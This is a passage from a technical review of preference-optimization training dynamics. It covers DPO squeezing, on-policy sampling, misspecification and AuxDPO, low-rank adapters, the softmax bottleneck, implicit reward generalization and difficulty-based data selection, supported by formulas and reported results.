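| Rejected response | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls faster than the preferred one |
| Rewrites of the preferred response | Rise slightly, then fall | Fall faster than the original |
| Preferred response to another training prompt | Rises slowly | Falls |
| Shuffled words | Fall throughout | Fall |
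| Likeliest token at each position | Rises | Rises much faster |

The SFT column fits the three factors. Early in training, G is large and similarity makes related text more likely along with the target. As the model learns the target, G shrinks, and related text becomes less likely again because probabilities must sum to one. Shuffled words gain almost nothing from similarity, so their probability falls from the start. Answers to other training prompts slowly become more likely, which suggests one source of hallucination, since a model may answer one question with material from another. Similarity within the network also differs from similarity in meaning, since texts written by ChatGPT strongly affected one another regardless of their content.

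Under DPO, rewrites of the preferred response lost probability more slowly than rewrites of the rejected one, although the model trained on neither. This is good evidence that training on a response also affects similar responses. The evidence for squeezing is in the last row of the table. Ren and Sutherland fed the model the preferred response up to each position and recorded the log-probability of its likeliest next token. The sum over all positions rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, while the probability of almost every tracked response fell. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred response from −130 to −90.

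These likeliest tokens don't necessarily form a response the model would write, because the model predicts each one from the preceding text of the preferred response, not from the previous likeliest tokens. The measurement shows that the model's predictions became sharper. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening also explains why models repeat phrases after long DPO training.

In an experiment that varied the amount of SFT before DPO, responses lost probability faster during DPO after ten epochs of SFT than after one epoch or none. Longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected response less likely, and both changes strengthen squeezing in the softmax calculation.

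### Running SFT on both responses first

If the problem comes from pushing down unlikely responses, making the rejected response more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this with Qwen1.5 1.8B on HH-RLHF. They ran two epochs of SFT on the preferred responses for one model and on both the preferred and rejected responses for the other, then gave both models the same DPO training. The table shows how often judges preferred answers from the model trained on both kinds of response.

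| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on worse answers made the model slightly worse at first, but after DPO it did better than a model without that training. During DPO, its other responses also lost probability more slowly, and the most likely tokens gained less. The comparison used about 1,000 test questions, so the 51.5 per cent win rate with Claude as judge is within sampling error of a tie, but the result after four epochs is clear with either judge.

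The experiment changed more than the strength of squeezing. The second model also saw twice as many SFT examples and had a different reference model. Given the result before DPO, extra training alone is unlikely to explain the gain, but the different reference could have contributed. SFT had raised the probability of the rejected responses, so the new reference probably ranked more pairs wrongly at the start, and a better starting ranking therefore doesn't seem to be the reason for the gain.

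### Where the assumptions may fail

The formula describes one training step. To explain a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable, even if its absolute size changes. For digit images they could calculate K directly, and the ranking of influences was fairly stable after about 30 messy epochs. For language models this calculation takes too much computation, so they estimated a lower bound on K from the observed changes in log-probability. The bound was fairly stable during both SFT and DPO, but this is indirect evidence because the bound comes from the same changes that K is supposed to explain.

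The assumption is most likely to fail when training substantially changes the model's internal representations, which could happen with a high learning rate or many epochs. The squeezing proof doesn't cover such changes because it treats the features as fixed.

The proof also covers only one token at a time. A model generating its own text soon reaches contexts that appear in neither training response, and small changes to early tokens can alter everything after them. The most likely token at each position may also belong to a good answer, in which case the only harm squeezing does on that prompt is to reduce variety. The tracked models had at most 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on a few thousand examples for up to ten epochs, many more than developers normally use for DPO.

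### Why on-policy pairs suffer less

An off-policy dataset can contain a rejected response that the model would write once in a billion attempts, and DPO will push down its probability in every epoch. On-policy sampling would almost never produce that response. The rejected responses it does produce are fairly likely under the model, and pushing them down leaves more probability for other responses, as in the row of the earlier table where the step lowers A.

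The benefit is easy to quantify for a single token. Suppose that the model draws token y with probability p_y and that y is then rejected with probability L_y. Averaged over draws, the downward pushes change the score of token i by

$$s\,p_i\,(\bar L-L_i),\qquad \bar L=\sum_y p_y L_y.$$

If the judge rejects at random, every L is the same and the pushes cancel exactly. If the judge always rejects D and rejects the other tokens half the time, one average step of size 1 raises A's score by 0.004 and lowers D's by 0.005. The off-policy step against D raised A's score by 0.80 and lowered D's by 0.99. On-policy training therefore does little to suppress very rare bad responses, but users rarely see those responses.

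Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for DPO in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. A gradient step raises a response if it wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies, and lowers it if it wins less often. At the start of training, this implied win rate is one half for every response. The size of the change is proportional to how often the response appears in the data, which for on-policy data is how often the model generates it.

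The theorem treats each response separately, so the probability of a response that never appears in the data doesn't change. In a real softmax it would, because probabilities must sum to one. The theorem leaves out this dependence, so squeezing can't arise in the analysis. Training on a single pair raised the preferred response's probability, as the theorem predicts, but training on a full dataset lowered it for many preferred responses. The paper attributes this drop partly to similar meanings across responses.

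They also tested better sampling with an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. They replaced UltraFeedback's preferred responses with the model's own best samples, as scored by a reward model. The resulting model won 52.7 per cent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and a second round with fresh samples raised this to 58.6 per cent. However, the method was designed to improve the preferred responses, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of pushing down unlikely rejected ones. The second round also added training, which may explain part of its gain.

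Ren and Sutherland did not track on-policy DPO either, because its responses change from round to round. The explanation fits the mathematics well, but there are few direct measurements. On-policy data also don't prevent every kind of displacement. Training Gemma and Llama on refusal pairs they had generated themselves still lowered their refusal rates, and a response that starts out likely becomes unlikely as training pushes it down.

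*SPS* (2026) reports that squeezing also occurs in reinforcement learning, even though the training uses fresh samples throughout. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) explains why with a formula, which shows that lowering the probability of an error token raises every other token's score in proportion to the product of the two tokens' probabilities. An unlikely error therefore causes only a small change, but the most likely alternative still gains the most.

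### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

Several later methods act directly on Ren and Sutherland's diagnosis. *Gradient-Gated DPO* detects rejected responses with low probability and reduces the step on them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, do something similar for models that read images. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by

$$w_c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell-\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}}{\tau}\right),$$

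where ℓ̄ is its current average log-probability per token, ℓ_floor is a threshold and τ controls how sharply the weight changes. With a threshold of −2 and a τ of 0.5, a rejected response averaging −1 per token keeps 88 per cent of its weight, and one averaging −4 keeps 2 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO's gradient weight shrinks too late, and point to pairs where σ(β × relative margin) is between 0.8 and 0.99, or relative margins of about 14 to 46 nats when β is 0.1. On Qwen2.5-VL 72B, their method scored 74.6 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, compared with 71.1 for DPO and 71.8 for SFT. The full method also used mostly on-policy rejected responses and a modified SFT stage. They describe that stage as keeping rejected responses from becoming too unlikely, but their published loss penalizes those responses for being too likely, the opposite of what Ren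 and Sutherland did.

### Avoiding directions of high curvature

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) also keep the features fixed, but they describe squeezing through curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes. They divide the gap between the model's probabilities and the target, p − e, into components along directions of different curvature λ. A downward step of size s multiplies each component by about 1 + sλ, so the components along the directions of highest curvature grow fastest. In the four-token example, the direction of highest curvature mostly shifts probability between A and B, the two tokens where the squeezing occurred.

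Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes the gradient at a slightly shifted point and so takes account of curvature. With the right sign for the shift, the growth factor becomes

$$1+s\,(\lambda-c\lambda^2),$$

where c depends on the size of the shift. If s is 0.1 and c is 1, growth at a curvature of 0.3 falls from 3 to 2.1 per cent per step, while growth at a curvature of 0.05 barely changes. Luo and colleagues shift only the output layer, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to training time.

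In runs with GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, the method raised the probability of preferred responses and kept the most likely responses from becoming more likely. Pythia's win rate against the SFT model rose from 84.2 per cent with ordinary DPO to 89.6 per cent on Reddit summaries, and from 70.5 to 72.3 per cent on HH-RLHF. These gains are for the best shift size tested, and a smaller one gave 69.5 per cent on HH-RLHF, below ordinary DPO. SAM also improves generalization in ordinary supervised learning, so higher win rates don't by themselves confirm that squeezing was the problem, and the tracked probabilities are better evidence for it.

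Luo and colleagues also repeated the on-policy refusal experiment on Gemma 2B IT with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. DPO lowered refusals on training prompts only from 80.5 to 77.0 per cent, a much smaller fall than Razin and colleagues had found. On test prompts, refusals fell from 72.3 to 70.8 per cent with DPO and rose to 75.4 per cent with SAM. Those percentages match a test set of 65 prompts, so DPO would have lost one refusal and SAM gained two. Combining SAM with CHES filtering raised test refusals further, to 87.7 per cent.

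### Squeezing or overlapping gradients?

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, attribute the fall in preferred responses to overlap between the two responses' gradients, g⁺ and g⁻, and say that this explains the squeezing effect. Let r be the strength of the upward push divided by that of the downward push, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients. If ρ is positive, a small step preserves the preferred response and lowers the rejected one only when

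$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}\;\le\;r\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}.$$

Both responses become less likely when r is below this band, and both become more likely when r is above it. In DPO, r is always 1. For example, if ‖g⁺‖² = 1, ‖g⁻‖² = 2 and the inner product of the two gradients is 1.2, the band runs from 1.2 to 1.67. DPO's r is below that, so the preferred response becomes less likely.

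The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. With fixed features, the inner product between the gradients for B and D is proportional to

$$\sum_j p_j^2-p_B-p_D=0.664-0.15-0.01=0.504.$$

If the four tokens were equally likely, the overlap would be −0.25, and lowering D would raise B. A peaked distribution creates overlap even between unrelated tokens, so squeezing is one source of the overlap that Chen, Wu and colleagues measure. Their equations cover only the two responses in the pair, so they can't be used to predict where the lost probability goes. Ren and Sutherland's account predicts that it goes to whatever output was already most likely.

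Chen, Wu and colleagues propose a remedy called reward calibration, which rescales the two pushes so that r equals ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, this changes the preferred response's first-order movement from −0.2 to +0.18 and the rejected one's from −0.8 to −0.25. The margin then grows by 0.43 instead of 0.6.

Among the DPO runs, calibration raised benchmark scores most on Mistral 7B, where the average over six tests went from 24.3 to 36.4. Without calibration, the model scored 22.7 per cent on ARC, a four-option science test where guessing gets about 25, so calibration mainly prevented a training failure. On Qwen2.5 7B, where ordinary DPO worked normally, calibration raised the average only from 44.8 to 45.3.

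## Which preferences can a model's form not express?

Rebalancing the two pushes can fix a pair only if some setting of the parameters ranks it correctly without misranking others. There may be no such setting, because the way the model computes probabilities can make a pair incompatible with the rest of the data, even if the pair is clear, correctly labelled and easy to satisfy alone. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't account for this, since it is derived as if training could set the probability of each response freely.

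### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study what DPO does when that assumption fails. Every setting of the parameters implies a reward for each response, β log(π/π_ref). Let R be the set of all rewards that some setting can produce. If R contains the true rewards, DPO finds the same policy as RLHF. If it doesn't, the problem is what statisticians call misspecification. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO, even with unlimited data, then chooses the rewards in R that minimise

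$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}(r)\big),$$

where n is the number of times the data compare responses i and j, p* is the true probability that a rater prefers i, and p(r) is the probability that the rewards r imply. DPO therefore projects the true preferences onto the ones the model can express. A pair that appears ten times as often counts ten times as much, so the make-up of the dataset decides which preferences survive.

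Their example has one prompt, three responses and a single parameter t. The probabilities of the responses are proportional to

$$(e^{t},\ e^{-t},\ 1),$$

and the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The correct order is therefore second, first, third. Ranking the second response above the first requires a negative t, but ranking the first above the third requires a positive t. No value of t satisfies both pairs, although each is easy to satisfy alone.

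The reference model has t = 0 and gives each response a probability of one third. With a beta of 1, the implied reward differences are 2t between the first and second responses, t between the first and third, and −t between the second and third. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives

$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(2t)-\sigma(-1)\big]+n_{13}\big[\sigma(t)-\sigma(1)\big]+n_{23}\big[\sigma(t)-\sigma(-2)\big]=0.$$

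The table shows the solutions that Gopalan and colleagues report for two datasets.

| Comparisons (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | t | First response | Second response (best) | Third response (worst) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.895 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |

In the unbalanced dataset, 50 of the 60 comparisons are between the first and third responses. DPO ranks that pair correctly but, as a result, misranks both pairs that involve the second response, which is the best. That response falls from a tie to last place, and the average reward falls too. More data in the same proportions or longer training would not help, because this result already minimizes the loss. With equal counts for each pair, the best response ranks highest and the average reward rises, but the third response,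 which is the worst, still ranks above the first.

Equal counts don't always work either. If the reference model starts at t = 2, the same equation applies to the change in t, and DPO moves t to about 1.57. The first response's probability falls from 87 to 80 per cent, and most of the lost probability goes to the worst response, which rises from 12 to 17 per cent. The average reward drops from 0.90 to 0.87.

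RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward in this way. The reference model has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy with a lower average reward would score worse than the reference. But RLHF still can't produce the correct order here, because no value of t does.

### Adding offsets to the rewards

AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, aims for the policy that RLHF would choose. Their analysis assumes a large beta, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, so that log-probabilities change almost linearly with the parameters. Under this approximation, adding an offset δ to the rewards doesn't change the RLHF policy as long as

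$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]=0.$$

In the example, the gradients of the three log-probabilities are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires equal offsets for the first two responses. The true rewards then split into two parts:

$$(1,\,2,\,0)=(-0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)+(1.5,\ 1.5,\ 0).$$

The policy can express the first part by setting t to −0.5. The second part is an offset that makes no difference to RLHF. DPO has to fit all the comparisons with the first part alone, which is why their frequencies matter so much. AuxDPO trains the model together with an offset for every response in the dataset, and penalises offsets that break the condition. It reached t = −0.5 with both datasets, where the best response has a probability of 51 per cent and the average reward is 1.20.

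That value is the optimum only under the linear approximation. With a beta of 1, the exact RLHF optimum is close to t = −1, where the average reward is 1.42. Under AuxDPO, the worst response also still ranks above the first, at 30 per cent to 19 per cent.

Gopalan and colleagues then tested AuxDPO on language models. They made preference pairs from MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten possible answers each, by matching the correct answer with an incorrect one. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered held-out questions correctly after training on these pairs or on UltraFeedback.

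| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| DPOP | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

AuxDPO beat DPO by about 5 points when the training and test questions came from the same source, and by 12 points when they didn't. Ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference data, followed a similar pattern. For Qwen3 0.6B, training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy by 8 per cent relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18 per cent.

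These results don't show that misspecification limited DPO. Gopalan and colleagues argue that a language model is misspecified because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, but it also has far more parameters than there are responses in a training set. Their version of UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs, or 680,000 responses, and Llama 3.1 8B has 8.03 billion parameters. If the gradients of those responses are linearly independent, then under the same linear approximation, the parameters can be set to give every training pair any desired margin.

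A model's limited form is therefore unlikely to be why a training pair stays wrong when all the parameters are trained. Similar gradients make a pair slower to learn, but the model can still learn it. Misspecification is more plausibly a problem for responses outside the training set, whose probabilities change as a side effect of training. The larger gains on unfamiliar data fit this explanation.

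Linear independence also weakens the justification for AuxDPO. If the gradients of the training responses are independent, the only offset that satisfies the condition exactly on them is zero. For large models, the method enforces the condition only approximately within each batch, and it adds a term that keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero. An offset can also supply part of a pair's margin, which reduces the gradient weight on that pair. Some of AuxDPO's success may come from this reduced weight, and the experiments don't separate this effect from the one the method was designed to produce.

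### Low-rank adapters

The comparison between parameters and responses changes when a developer trains only a small part of the model. A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA, leaves a weight matrix frozen and trains a correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, setting r to 4 cuts the trainable values from 16.8 million to 32,768. The correction can then respond to only four features of the matrix's input and change the output in only four directions.

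A rank-one adapter on the output layer can make preference pairs incompatible. Its correction to the token scores is b(a·h), where h is the hidden embedding, so every context gets the same pattern of changes, b, multiplied by the number a·h. Suppose four tokens, A to D, start with equal scores after two different prompts. The training pairs prefer A over B after both prompts, but C over D after the first and D over C after the second. Preferring A over B both times requires the two multipliers to have the same sign, while reversing the preference between C and D requires opposite signs. A rank-one adapter therefore can't satisfy all four comparisons. A rank-two adapter can, if the two hidden embeddings aren't multiples of each other.

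Adapters inside the network are less restricted, because the later layers are nonlinear and can turn the same small change into different effects in different contexts. They also often have plenty of trainable values. A rank-16 adapter on all the weight matrices in the layers of Llama 3 8B has about 42 million, far more than the number of responses in UltraFeedback.

Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of the model's layers they trained from 25 to 100 per cent. Accuracy generally rose with the share but improved little above 75 per cent. They also tested two more restricted set-ups, training only the last layer or only rank-4 adapters on that layer's attention matrices. AuxDPO substantially outperformed DPO in both, as one would expect if a smaller model class makes misspecification worse.

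The most restricted set-up may still have had enough parameters to fit its training data. Its adapters have about 53,000 trainable values in Llama 3.2 1B, while the two training sets had roughly 3,000 and 19,000 responses. The same adapters would be too small to fit arbitrary labels on all of UltraFeedback, because a linear model can usually satisfy only about two arbitrary comparisons per parameter, but real preferences follow patterns and need fewer parameters than arbitrary ones. Training only the last layer also limits what the model can change, regardless of rank. There is therefore little direct evidence that adapter rank keeps particular pairs wrong, although a developer can test for it by training the same pairs at a higher rank.

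### The output layer

Even when fine-tuning updates every parameter, the size of the model's hidden embedding limits which predictions it can make. The output layer computes a score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary from this embedding, which has D numbers, and D is usually much smaller than V. If each row of a table holds the scores for one context, the table has rank at most D, no matter how many contexts it covers. Converting the scores to log-probabilities subtracts a constant from each row, which can raise the rank by one.

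*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named this limit. It proves that if the true log-probabilities have a rank above D + 1, a model of width D must get the distribution wrong in at least one context. It also conjectures that natural language has a high rank, which would make the limit matter in practice.

The three-response policy above has the same form as an output layer of width one, because its scores are t times (1, −1, 0). The third response can never rank first, since its score always lies between the other two. A width of two allows more orders, but with four tokens, no choice of two-dimensional vectors gives more than 12 of the 24 possible orders.

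Ranking preference pairs demands much less than reproducing a whole distribution. If two tokens compete in the same context, the preferred one wins whenever

$$\langle W^+-W^-,\,h\rangle>0,$$

where W⁺ and W⁻ are the tokens' unembeddings. If several comparisons in that context have linearly independent difference vectors, some h satisfies all of them. A model with a width of 4,096 could in principle satisfy up to 4,096 such comparisons at one position, and a preference pair usually supplies only one. Whether the earlier layers can compute the right h is a separate matter that depends on the size of the network.

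Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a width of two is enough to give the most likely token the right probability to any desired precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. This works because the unembeddings can be placed evenly around a circle. When h points at the chosen token, making h longer raises that token's probability from 1/V towards 1. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends this to the m most likely tokens and shows that even a random output matrix can get their probabilities right for fairly large m.

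Trained models could still contain tokens that never rank first, as in the width-one example. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) reports such tokens in 13 of 150 public models, all of them translation models.

### Does the output layer limit current models?

The clearest evidence of harm comes from small models. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters got worse at predicting text late in pretraining. To isolate the output layer's effect, they froze several larger pretrained models and trained new output layers of limited rank on top of them. Performance dropped noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. Pythia 410M has a width of 1,024, compared with 4,096 for Llama 3 8B.

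They also estimated the rank of natural language by counting which words follow each four-word sequence. An accurate approximation took 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions, far more than most models have. But their experiments showed that a model can still predict well when its output layer approximates the ideal one poorly, so a high rank in the data doesn't necessarily cause a large loss.

Izzo (2026) tested the limit more directly in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*. He took about 84,000 contexts from Pythia's training data, counted the tokens that followed each one, and fitted the best possible table of scores with a rank of 2,560, the width of Pythia 2.8B. The table matched the counts far better than any trained Pythia model, including the one with 12 billion parameters. The output layer could therefore have expressed much better predictions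 than the models learned to make.

The fitted table had an advantage over a real network because it could use any vector for each context, while a network has to compute its vectors from the text. Izzo also notes that the sample is tiny compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions a Pythia model makes in training, and that the low rank may not hold in larger samples. Opinion hasn't fully settled, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as partly limiting what models can express in practice. None of these studies used preference pairs, but together they make output width an unlikely reason for a wrong ranking in a model with several billion parameters.

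A narrow output layer might instead slow down learning. During training, the loss produces one gradient value per token score, and the output layer passes only a D-dimensional projection of these values back to the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi measured the part that doesn't get through in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, and found that its length was 95 to 99 per cent of the full gradient's. The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the part that does get through still has 14 to 31 per cent of the full gradient's length.

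To test the consequences, they pretrained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model matched the lowest-rank model's final loss with about a sixteenth of the training text. Because a low rank also restricts what a model can express, a second experiment used an artificial language simple enough for any model with a width above one to represent, in which each sequence repeats a single symbol. A model of width 576 learned this language easily with a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols but failed with 131,072 at every learning rate they tried. But the amount of training text stayed the same, so each symbol was 128 times rarer in the larger vocabulary, which could explain some of the difficulty.

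When a preference pair consists of single tokens, the gradient of the margin with respect to h is W⁺ − W⁻, so changes in h barely move the margin if the two tokens have similar unembeddings. This too slows learning but doesn't rule it out, because training can also change the unembeddings.

### When a preference doesn't carry over to a paraphrase

A model that can fully express a preference may still learn only part of it from the training pairs. In RLHF, the explicit reward model computes a score from its final hidden embedding of the whole response. DPO trains an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), computed from the probabilities of the individual tokens. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this difference makes the implicit reward depend more on surface wording.

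Suppose an explicit and an implicit reward model are both trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", with their hidden embeddings held fixed. The explicit model learns to reward embeddings like the one that follows "Yes". "Sure" probably leads to a similar embedding, so its reward rises too. In the implicit model, training changes only the unembeddings of "Yes" and "No". The scores of "Sure" and "Never" don't change, so the model learns nothing about which is better. Razin, Lin and colleagues prove that in this setting the implicit reward model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens is exactly 50 per cent, however long training runs.

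In longer responses, the implicit reward of a paraphrase can even move the wrong way. How much a push on one token affects another depends on a coefficient that, when both tokens follow contexts with the same predicted probabilities p, is

$$\mathbf 1[a=b]-p_a-p_b+\sum_v p_v^2.$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.4 and a third token 0.1, the coefficient is +0.42 for "Yes" with itself and −0.48 for "Yes" with "Sure". Raising the probability of "Yes" therefore lowers that of "Sure", its most likely substitute. Lowering the probability of a rejected phrase can likewise raise that of other phrases with the same meaning.

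Razin, Lin and colleagues produced this reversal in a controlled experiment. For prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement, they wrote four preferred responses that expressed agreement and four rejected responses that expressed disagreement. They then trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models still scored 100 per cent, while the implicit models scored about 2 per cent. A model with no preference between the paraphrases would have scored 50 per cent, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the paraphrases that expressed disagreement in almost every case.

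The experiment used only four fixed phrasings on each side, which made it unusually easy to learn the wording instead of the meaning. Tests on ordinary datasets, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, showed smaller and less consistent gaps. The table shows the share of pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
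| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on one mathematics dataset, the implicit reward was almost perfect on that dataset but close to chance on mathematics from another source. After training on UltraFeedback, however, it beat the explicit reward by 10 points on mathematics and code. Reliance on wording doesn't explain the UltraFeedback result, and Razin, Lin and colleagues leave its cause to future work.

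They did rule out some other explanations for the gaps. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close them, and neither did training explicit models on the hidden embeddings of every token in the response. They also tested the proposal that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must learn to write good responses as well. Their test was a puzzle that asks for a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3 per cent of held-out pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0 per cent, but never wrote a correct route.

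The puzzle also shows that high reward accuracy can tell us little about what a model outputs. Razin, Lin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ while multiplying the probability of a correct response by at most exp(δ/β). With a margin of 1 and a β of 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. A correct answer that starts at one in a trillion would rise to at most about one in 45 million, so users would still almost never see it.

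Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found smaller differences in an earlier comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward on three datasets, starting from Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out data from the same source, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52 per cent of the experiments, nearly a tie. On data from other sources it was more accurate in over 90 per cent, but the implicit reward's accuracy was only 3 points lower on average and 7 at most. These tests covered chat, summaries and web-based answers, so they don't contradict the implicit reward's better results on mathematics and code.

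Those few points affected further training. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B, labelling the model's new responses with either the explicit or the implicit reward. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1 to 13.9 per cent with the explicit reward and to 11.1 per cent with the implicit one. A developer who uses a DPO-trained model to label new pairs can therefore carry its errors on unfamiliar wording into the next round.

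## Are the hardest pairs beyond the model's capacity, or trained with the wrong loss?

A large model has enough parameters to fit almost any set of training pairs, but fitting every pair may not produce the best model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, got higher win rates by leaving out the hardest pairs and concluded that these pairs exceed the model's capacity. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, replied that hard pairs are useful when the model trains on them with SFT instead of DPO. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do because the two groups define "hard" differently.

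### Measuring difficulty

Gao and colleagues measure difficulty by a pair's learned step, the earliest step after which beta times the relative margin stays above a threshold of 0.4:

$$\mathrm{LS}=\min\{\,t:\ \beta m_s>0.4\ \text{ for all } s>t\,\},$$

where m_s is the relative margin at step s. With the beta of 0.01 used in their training runs, the threshold corresponds to a relative margin of 40 nats. A pair that crosses it at step 200, falls back at step 300 and crosses it for good at step 350 has a learned step of 350.

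The learned step is calculated only on held-out pairs, so it measures how soon training on other pairs teaches the model to favour the preferred response in a held-out pair. The study tracked 300 UltraFeedback test pairs while training four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, ten times each on different subsets of the data. The models learned the pairs in a similar order in all 40 runs.

Finding the learned step requires evaluating the model after every update, so Gao and colleagues substitute validation loss, which requires less computation. They split the dataset in half, train a model with DPO on each half and record its loss on the other half. They do this for three random splits and average each pair's three losses. The rank correlation between the average learned step and the average validation loss was between 0.92 and 0.93 for every model.

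Both measures use the relative margin, so a pair can count as easy even if the model still ranks it wrongly.

### Training without the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues trained SFT versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on UltraFeedback and on Argilla's DPO mix, a smaller and cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs. They compared three schedules: all pairs in random order, all pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest pairs in random order. In the sorted runs, win rates fell once training reached the hardest pairs, by an average of 9.4 per cent on UltraFeedback. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

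Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest pairs in order of difficulty. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates (%). Selective DPO used the easiest half of UltraFeedback, while DPO and SimPO used the whole dataset.

| Method | Mistral 7B, length-controlled | Mistral 7B, raw | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled | Llama 3 8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
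| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 25.3 |

The reported gain of 9 to 16 per cent is in percentage points of raw win rate. The length-controlled gains are 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method favours longer responses. They also chose the 50 per cent cut-off using win rates on the same 805 AlpacaEval questions, with a reward model as judge, which probably inflates the result a little.

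Dropping the hard pairs, as Selective DPO does, gave all four models lower scores than DPO did on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics problems. Mistral scored 40.7 per cent after SFT, 30.4 after DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the fact that many of the hard pairs involve mathematics, and to Mistral often giving correct answers in a conversational form that the scoring program didn't accept. Keeping 60 per cent of the pairs instead of 50 raised Mistral's score to 28.6.

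### What the controls rule out

Gao and colleagues tested three other explanations by training Mistral 7B on the Argilla pairs. The first was that the hard pairs are mislabelled. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40 per cent did not prevent the decline, so they conclude that label errors are not the main cause.

This control only rules out that most of those labels are wrong. If 30 per cent are wrong, flipping every label makes 70 per cent wrong. On UltraFeedback, flipping only the labels that a reward model disagreed with raised the length-controlled win rate by less than a point for both Mistral and Llama. That is better evidence that label errors are not the main cause, although it depends on the reward model's accuracy.

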